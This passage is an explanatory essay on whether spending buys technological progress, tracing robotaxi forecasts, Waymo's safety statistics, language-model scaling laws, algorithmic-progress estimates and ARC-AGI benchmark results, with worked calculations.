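| Waymo, 2018 | 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo gave roughly 70,000 rides a day in early 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had a few driverless cars in one city in early 2026 |

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver. All five forecasts came from people who were building the cars, a situation in which Armstrong and Sotala expected managers to estimate badly.

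The cost of the whole effort is much harder to estimate. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017) added up more than 160 publicly announced deals between August 2014 and June 2017 and got nearly $80 billion. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) shows that two takeovers made up most of that total. One was Qualcomm's $47 billion offer for the chipmaker NXP, which Qualcomm abandoned in 2018. The other was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and that money went to Mobileye's shareholders. The remaining deals add up to less than $20 billion, but Brookings could not count what carmakers spent internally.

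The Week's *Tech leaders promised we'd be riding in driverless vehicles by now* gives an estimate of $100 billion from 2010 to 2021, which Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later* traces to the consultants McKinsey. McKinsey's *The road ahead for mobility investment* gives a newer total of $231 billion in disclosed investment in "autonomous" technology since 2010. That category is broad and the figure counts investments, so it doesn't measure what engineers spent on robotaxis. The two totals overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The figures for single companies are more useful. *Booking.com of robotaxi*, from the private-company research firm Sacra, says Cruise spent over $10 billion and Waymo has raised over $27 billion.

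### Four companies with the same goal

Ford put $1 billion into the startup Argo AI in 2017, and Volkswagen later became its other main backer. In October 2022 the two carmakers closed it. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, so it would spend the money on driver assistance instead. That same month Anthony Levandowski, a co-founder of Google's driverless car project, said no other industry had "invested so many dollars in R&D" and "delivered so little" (Landymore, *Godfather of Self-Driving Cars Says the Tech Is Going Nowhere*).

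Cruise got further, with 100 robotaxis in San Francisco in September 2022 and plans for 5,000, according to The Conversation. In October 2023 a human driver there knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the whole video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

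Tesla instead sells driver-assistance software to its customers and learns from their driving, so it has far more data than its rivals. Sacra puts Tesla's fleet at more than seven million cars, and customers have driven billions of miles with the software on. Even so, heise's *Robotaxis* (2026) reported early in the year that Tesla had only a few driverless cars, all in Austin, Texas. Tesla's data is limited because when a customer prevents a crash by taking the wheel, nobody finds out for certain what the car would have done.

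Waymo is the only one of the four with a large driverless service. Its larger budget may have helped, since Alphabet could afford to wait longer than General Motors. But Waymo also started four years before Cruise existed, and it kept a safety driver in most of its cars for years while others were promising mass production. Four companies are too few to tell which of these mattered most, but $10 billion and a working prototype were not enough to produce a large driverless service.

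### Why the last part cost so much

Engineers testing a prototype meet common situations every day, but there are so many kinds of rare situations that they may never meet some of them. Brookings mentions a cyclist in Austin who confused a Google car by rocking back and forth to balance at a red light, and kangaroos in Australia whose hopping Volvo's engineers struggled to predict. If a dangerous situation comes up once in ten million miles, Google's cars had an 88% chance of never meeting it in the roughly 1.3 million miles they drove in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Each improvement also makes the next one slower to find, because when a car fails every 10,000 miles instead of every 1,000, engineers need ten times as much driving to collect the same number of failures. Simulation helps, since a computer can replay a near miss thousands of times with small changes, but engineers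 first have to know that the situation exists.

Proving that the car is safe takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, worked out how much. They used the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The chance of driving one mile without a death at that rate is

R = 1 − 0.0000000109

and the chance of driving n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is safer than this, testers need to drive so far without a death that a car with the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of managing it. Setting Rⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

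n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles they must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same calculation for injuries requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

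The 275 million miles must also be free of deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. Even a car five times safer than a human driver would have a 45% chance of at least one death in the first 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the car's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if that rate is close to the human one. Strictly, a major change to the software restarts the count, because the earlier miles were driven with different software.

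Errors are also more serious in driving. A chess program that blunders loses a game, and a person can check a language model's answer before using it, but nobody has time to check the decisions of a car moving at 30 miles an hour. A company can also lose permission to operate after one crash, even one that somebody else started, as Cruise did.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo (2026) has published the best figures on how driverless cars compare with people. They cover 220 million miles without a human driver in five areas, up to the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same places, its cars had:

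- 94% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off
- 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury

The comparison counts every crash a Waymo was involved in, whoever was at fault. Waymo also estimates that its cars had 47 fewer serious or fatal crashes than people would have had. Together with the 94% reduction, that implies about 3 crashes where about 50 were expected. Luck can't easily explain so large a gap, even though three is a small number. If the cars' true rate would produce nine such crashes on average, it would still be less than a fifth of the human rate.

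Waymo calculated these figures itself, so they should be treated with caution. But it has to report crashes to federal regulators, and a journal accepted an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 56.7 million miles. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said that Waymo now drives enough miles for a direct comparison, and that consistent results across cities support its conclusions. I would worry more about the estimate of 50 than the count of 3, because the estimate depends on matching human crash records to the roads and hours that Waymo drives. Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets, not freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

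The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, which includes rural roads and motorcycles, human drivers would have had only two or three deaths in 220 million miles. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week by June, so it would have passed 275 million miles in about July, but those miles were not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Kalra and Paddock were right that no company could prove its cars' safety on deaths by test-driving them before release, and Waymo collected most of its evidence by carrying passengers.

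Driverless cars still fail on rare occasions. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, a mistake human drivers learn to avoid before they get a licence.

### Does more compute make a safer driver?

Waymo's researchers have also tested whether driving software improves with scale, as language models do. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 neural networks on recordings of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks had between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers. Each one received five seconds of traffic and had to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The best error for a given amount of compute fitted the formula

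L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

Here L is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants, with b negative. The first term shrinks as compute grows, but L∞ doesn't, so it sets a floor under the error. Some of that floor may come from the unpredictability of people on the road, but the researchers mainly suspect their limited data, overlap among the training examples, and the simplified scene descriptions given to the networks. If so, better data would lower the floor, but more compute alone would not.

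For the same training compute, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data. A small network can run quickly on a computer in the car, but somebody has to drive the miles to collect the data. Baniodeh and colleagues found that Waymo could partly substitute the driving of other vehicles that its cars had recorded. Ten miles of another vehicle's driving were about as useful for training as two or three miles driven by a Waymo safety driver.

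They then let the networks drive in 30-second simulations. This test was more interesting because earlier studies had found that better prediction often didn't lead to better driving. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had in the original recording. Failures fell as compute rose, along a curve similar in shape to the one for prediction error.

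This is good evidence that scale helps, but it doesn't show how safe a larger network would be. The compute budgets spanned only a little more than a factor of 100, which the researchers say is too narrow to establish a law for failures. They also count dawdling and crashing equally as failures, so collisions may have fallen faster or slower than the total. The most important limitation is that the recordings cover only 5.6 million miles. At US rates, people driving that far would cause about four reported injuries and 0.06 deaths. The networks therefore learned from very few crashes that injure or kill, and a curve fitted to their errors can't show how much compute would halve deaths.

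### Where the cars can go now

In February 2026 Waymo raised another $16 billion, and Fortune (2026) put its service at more than 400,000 rides a week. Sacra estimated about 500,000 for the same month. The firmest figure is from California's regulator, which recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month Waymo also opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described a further expansion that took about a week.

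Waymo has reached the target if that means a taxi that drives itself around chosen cities. It did so in one small area three years after Brin's date, and in many cities several years later. It is still far from the million trips a day in its 2018 plan. The cars also depend on remote staff who can give guidance in ambiguous situations. Nobody sells a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a competent person could, which is what many buyers understood the promises to mean.

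Developing driverless cars was mostly grind. By 2016 the companies already had laser sensors, detailed maps and neural networks. They have since replaced much of the software with larger networks, but no single idea changed the field as much as Monte Carlo search and value networks changed computer Go. Yet the forecasts were wrong by years. Armstrong and Sotala's case for predicting grind assumes that managers can roughly list the work, but the companies discovered much of it only by driving.

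Cost is also a problem. Sacra estimates Waymo's revenue at $355 million a year as of February 2026, so the $27 billion it has raised equals about 76 years of sales at that level, before paying for any cars or staff. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger. Revenue is growing quickly, though, and Sacra thinks startups such as Wayve and Waabi could build a driving system with a fifth to a third of the capital, because newer software needs less mapping and custom engineering for each city. Neither has yet shown this by running a driverless service on Waymo's scale.

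## Training larger language models

Waymo's scaling law has the same form as those researchers had already fitted to language models. The earlier formulas gave AI companies a reason to spend billions of dollars on larger models, because a company could estimate the result of a training run before paying for it. But the formulas predict how well a model guesses the next word of a text, not how well it does the work customers pay for.

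### What developers scale

Pretraining is the first and most general stage of a language model's training. The developer collects a large amount of text and divides it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve these predictions.

A developer can increase the number of parameters, N, or the number of training tokens, D. Together they determine the compute, C, because training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment:

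C ≈ 6ND

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers measure progress by the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and a probability of one in five would reduce the loss to 1.61. No model can reach zero, because writers aren't completely predictable. For example, hundreds of names could follow "My sister is called".

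### The laws of 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased parameters, data or compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

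Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss a model could reach, like L∞ in Waymo's formula, and it is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the formula implies that the large models of the time were trained on too little text for their size.

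| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Limited data hurt the performance of Gopher, DeepMind's largest model, almost five times as much as limited size did, so making it larger would have helped very little. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and took much less compute to run.

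"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. With a thousand times more compute, they would use about 32 times as many of each. Under Kaplan's advice, they would have made the model about 170 times larger but trained it on only six times as much text.

The disagreement came partly from the schedule for adjusting a model's parameters, which sets large adjustments early in a training run and small ones at the end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss partway through a long run is worse than the loss at the end of a shorter run with its own complete schedule. Models trained on little text therefore looked worse than they should have, which made increasing model size seem the better use of extra compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in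 AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that found other causes, including the small size of Kaplan's models and the exclusion of some parameters from the count.

For about two years, leading developers followed a scaling law that led them to misallocate much of their compute. The law correctly predicted that larger models would perform better, but it didn't show that developers could have trained better models with the same money.

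### What it costs to halve the loss

The part of the loss above E is called the reducible loss. If a developer always splits the compute in the best way, both shortfalls in Hoffmann's formula shrink in proportion to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). The size of that exponent is

0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

and halving the reducible loss therefore multiplies the compute by

2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90

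Halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,100 in total.

Computing prices aren't falling nearly fast enough to offset this increase. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold. At those rates, compute would take about 3.4 years to grow 90-fold. A dollar would then buy about four times as much compute, so spending would still have to rise about 23-fold.

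The factor of 90 is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data, refitted the formula and got somewhat larger exponents, with which halving takes about 50 times the compute. Other measurements gave smaller exponents. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 and cite a study with exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Hoffmann's team had used different text and a different way of dividing it into tokens. With exponents in that range, halving takes between 700 and 1,900 times the compute.

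Kaplan's formula has no E, so its exponent of 0.05 describes the whole loss and not just the reducible part. This is why it seems far worse, with one halving taking a million times the compute (2^20). Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.69 is irreducible. With ten times the compute, Hoffmann's exponent reduces the remaining 0.81 to 0.57, which lowers the total loss by about 10%. Kaplan's lowers it by about 11%. The two formulas nearly agree over that range and diverge only when extended well beyond it. In Kaplan's formula, enough compute eventually halves the loss to 1.25, while in Hoffmann's the loss can never fall below 1.69.

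Extending either formula is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes its own data well when fitted to all of it. When fitted only to the smaller runs, the formula predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, that people had been too encouraged by such curves. He agreed that a trend holding over so many orders of magnitude is impressive, but argued that it shows very poor returns, which are easy to overlook on a graph where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. On this view, the curves support the rate reading of the resource assumption but count against the cost reading.

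*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β are nearly equal under Hoffmann's method, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as the budget grows. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of customers may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, since it pays extra for training once and then saves money on every answer.

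### How well the loss predicts ability

A small fall in the loss sometimes brings a large gain in ability, which makes the cost easier to accept. Imagine that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a calculation, and that a model's probability of getting these tokens right rises from 10% to 90%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002. However, a larger fall may come entirely from better guesses about names and punctuation.

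OpenAI could predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some abilities remained hard to predict.

More recent studies have also found mixed results. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a series of small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, using about 1% of the larger models' compute. Their predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by about seven points on average on four others. In a 2025 survey of published results, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Small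 changes in the setup, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

This makes the loss a poor basis for promising a product. In the handwriting example, the engineers could predict the percentage of pages their system would read correctly. A language model's developer can often predict only the loss and has to guess what customers will be able to do with the model.

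Larger models did worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022, researchers offered up to $250,000 in prizes for examples and chose 11 winning tasks. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model reads about a person who takes a bet with good odds and loses, and must say whether the decision was right. The decision was right because the odds were good, but larger models were more likely to judge it by its outcome.

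Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the same 11 tasks on a model trained with about five times as much compute as any in the contest. Only four still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell with model size and then recovered. They suggested that these tasks contain an easier, misleading task, which medium-sized models learn to do and only larger ones learn to ignore. GPT-4 answered every question correctly when OpenAI tested it on hindsight neglect.

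Inverse scaling was weaker evidence against larger models than it first appeared. It still shows the risk of extrapolation, because anyone who extended the early trend would have predicted the wrong direction. Scale also did not remove every odd weakness. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a version of Google's Gemini won a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

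### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It was better than its predecessor at factual questions and conversation, but developers paid $75 per million tokens they sent it. Less than two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, for which they paid $2 for the same amount. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 performed as well as or better than GPT-4.5 on many important tasks, and that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers in July.

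GPT-4.5 shows how the assumption can hold on one reading and fail on another. More pretraining did improve performance, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown that the model's loss was higher than the company predicted. The model failed commercially because customers could get most of what they wanted for less than a thirtieth of the price.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than it had used for GPT-4.5, the first such drop between major versions. OpenAI had found that it could get more for its money by using a smaller model and spending more on the stages after pretraining, especially on teaching it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI expected total training compute to rise again once OpenAI had scaled up those later stages too.

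Progress did not slow down when training compute did. Epoch AI tracks it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Simply averaging the scores wouldn't work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old ones saturate. The index instead gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between them:

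score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Fitting the values to all the published scores at once allows two models to be compared through the benchmarks that other models share with them. Epoch AI set the scale by giving 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

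In early 2025, a forecast of abilities based only on the size of pretraining runs would have predicted a slowdown, while one that simply extended the index would have been about right. The likely reason is that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although more compute in pretraining also continues to help (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report, 2026).

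However, because the index is built from benchmarks, it can overstate the ability of models that developers train specifically to do well on those benchmarks.

### How much was bought and how much was discovered

If the same budget buys a better model every year, methods or data must be improving. Researchers measure this improvement as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and multiply it by the growth of actual compute to get the growth of "effective compute". Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year.

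Estimates for the last factor vary widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI put it at about 3, based on the losses of hundreds of language models. In 2025 Ho and others used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and got about 6. An analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggested it might be as high as 60 for matching an ability that an existing model has. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites published estimates whose ranges run from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

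Two groups ran experiments instead of comparing published models. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without particular inventions and concluded that the factor was about 2.1 between 2012 and 2023. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a combined improvement of 1.57 a year.

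The table combines each estimate with Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and investment. Because the factors multiply, each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 36% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 45% |
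| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 58% |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 64% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 60-fold | 76% |

Better methods and data could therefore account for between a quarter and three quarters of the growth. The highest estimates probably overstate how much was discovered, because reproducing an existing capability is easier than achieving it first. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have been made.

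### Inventions that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues raise a deeper problem with dividing the credit, which is that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers invented it. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they estimate a gain of about 350-fold from switching from the LSTM to an early transformer.

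Much of what looked like a stream of discoveries after 2017 may thus have been one discovery that became more valuable as companies spent more. In total, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the change from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's. The many smaller inventions they tested had little effect, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains.

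With an invention like this, how much credit goes to spending and how much to discovery depends on which is counted first. Suppose a new method makes compute 8 times as effective on a small budget and 350 times as effective on a budget 1,000 times larger. If a developer adopts the method first and then increases the budget, the method contributes a factor of 8 and the budget a factor of 43,750. If the developer increases the budget first, the budget contributes a factor of 1,000 and the method a factor of 350. Effective compute grows by a factor of 350,000 either way, and neither division of the credit is more correct.

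This matters for forecasts that multiply separate growth rates. If better methods help mainly because budgets keep growing, a slowdown in spending would also slow the gains from those methods. It could make new methods harder to discover too, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unimpressive in a small experiment, and researchers may need a large budget to notice it. Even Hoffmann's correction of Kaplan, which seems like pure insight, came from training hundreds of models.

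The evidence for this is still thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about leading models depend on extrapolating the curves by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues say that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so someone might find settings that narrow the gap. Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

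A rival explanation is that most of the improvement came from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that developers in 2022–2024 mostly made models larger and improved their data. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, objects that Gundlach and colleagues could easily have missed the effect of better data, because they measured the loss on a fixed collection of text. Better training text might help a model do useful tasks without making it better at predicting that collection.

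Patel and Han avoided the problem by scoring their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text collection to the 2025 one helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching to the newer model designs helped only as much as using 3.7 times the compute. But they warn against concluding that the designs mattered less. Many design changes are meant to keep large training runs from breaking down, so they don't help small runs that would have worked anyway. Better text may also help large models less, because they have room to learn from both good and bad text.

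Improving data depends more on routine work than on insight. Companies pay contractors to write and check examples, and they train programs to filter web pages. Epoch AI notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. To that extent, the data explanation supports the resource assumption, since companies paid for the improvement even if they didn't spend the money on compute. It also suggests a limit, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and a developer can remove the worst pages from an archive only once.

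### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker cites Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, as evidence that size is a poor guide to capability. Within a year, Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that outperformed it. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND formula, its training took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's total.

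The improvement is therefore fivefold when measured in compute, not 22-fold as it appears when measured in parameters. Most of it probably came from better data and training. That is still fast progress for less than a year. It also fits Hoffmann's formula, in which a small model can make up for its size with more text. Hooker is right that parameter counts mislead, but people who forecast from compute don't have to rely on them.

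Specialised models provide some stronger examples. R&D World reports that GPN-Star, a genome model with 200 million parameters, beat one nearly 200 times larger. In a narrow field, a design that suits the problem can evidently matter more than a large difference in size. This doesn't show that a small model could match a large one across all the subjects a general language model covers.

In The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’*, Hooker said that "scaling laws are broken now" and that making models bigger "is done". Her explanation was milder. She allowed that pretraining might still bring some gains, but doubted that anyone would make their model four times larger in the next year, as companies once did routinely. She also thought that later training stages gave much better returns for far less compute. A company could accept this argument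 about cost without doubting the scaling-law formulas. Hooker has a commercial interest in the question, since her company, Adaption Labs, is building an alternative to ever larger models.

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years, reached a similar view in its 2026 report. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years, but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Hooker was one of the 12 panel members, so the report is not entirely independent support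 for her position.

The panel's finding is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' observation that more pretraining still helps. A formula can remain accurate even as the text it requires runs out and the compute becomes too expensive. A large training run with enough good text would count against the formula if its loss were well above the prediction. Outsiders would probably not hear about such a run, because the leading companies no longer publish the sizes, training data or losses of their largest models.

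## Abstract puzzles and research mathematics

Several years of larger pretraining runs brought almost no improvement on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published in 2019. The original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles use small grids of coloured squares. In one public puzzle, each example shows crooked green lines on a black background, then the same grid with every area that the lines enclose filled in yellow. The solver sees a few such pairs and has to colour a new grid by the same rule, getting every square right.

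Most people find these puzzles easy. They are an unusual problem for a machine because nearly every puzzle has its own rule and, as *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out, the solver's only training examples are the few pairs shown.

### A test meant to resist bought skill

Chollet explained the design in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played 100 games and the other 10,000. The first is more intelligent on this definition because they learned more from each game. Similarly, a developer with unlimited training data can get a high score on any task known in advance, but that score is weak evidence of how well the system will do on the next task.

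Chollet therefore made 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept some secret. The puzzles require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes, so that people don't start with more relevant knowledge than machines.

In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations. GPT-3 solved none that year. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's best models in 2024, solved 5%, and the very large GPT-4.5 solved about 10% in early 2025. Chollet said in a 2025 talk that developers had increased pretraining about 50,000-fold since the test appeared. By that figure, scores rose roughly two percentage points for each tenfold increase in pretraining. At that rate, reaching 75% would have taken about 30 more tenfold increases.

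### Training models to reason

By then OpenAI had found a faster way. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI has published few details of the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described one of the same kind in January 2025:

1. The model writes several long attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check.
2. A program marks each final answer right or wrong.
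3. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model tries more problems.

This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, with the result of each game as the reward.

The method works badly on a model that almost never succeeds. If a model gets a problem right with probability p, the most it can learn on average from one right-or-wrong mark, in bits, is

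H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When p is a half, H is 1 bit. When p is one in a thousand, H is only 0.011 bits, so the model needs almost 90 times as many attempts to learn the same amount. Pretraining enabled models to solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to be practical, so the earlier spending mattered more than the ARC scores suggested.

In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute. In March 2025 ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, which leaves out puzzles that the search programs of 2020 could solve. A year later it released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small interactive games.

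| Test | Date | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 (GPT-3) | 0% | Negligible |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 (GPT-4o) | 5% | Under $1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 (early o3) | 87.5% | About $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | $0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | Under $1 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 37.6% | Just over $2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 77.1% | $0.96 |
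| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |

ARC Prize verified the scores from December 2024 onwards on "semi-private" tasks, which it doesn't publish but sends to the companies' servers during testing. Scores rose so fast that sceptical claims went out of date within weeks. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, put language models below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 and inferred that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges, but ARC Prize had verified a score of 77.1% the month before.

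### The price of thinking longer

The owner of a reasoning model can also spend more money on running it, by letting it reason for longer or by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing among the answers. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ enormously in cost, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task.

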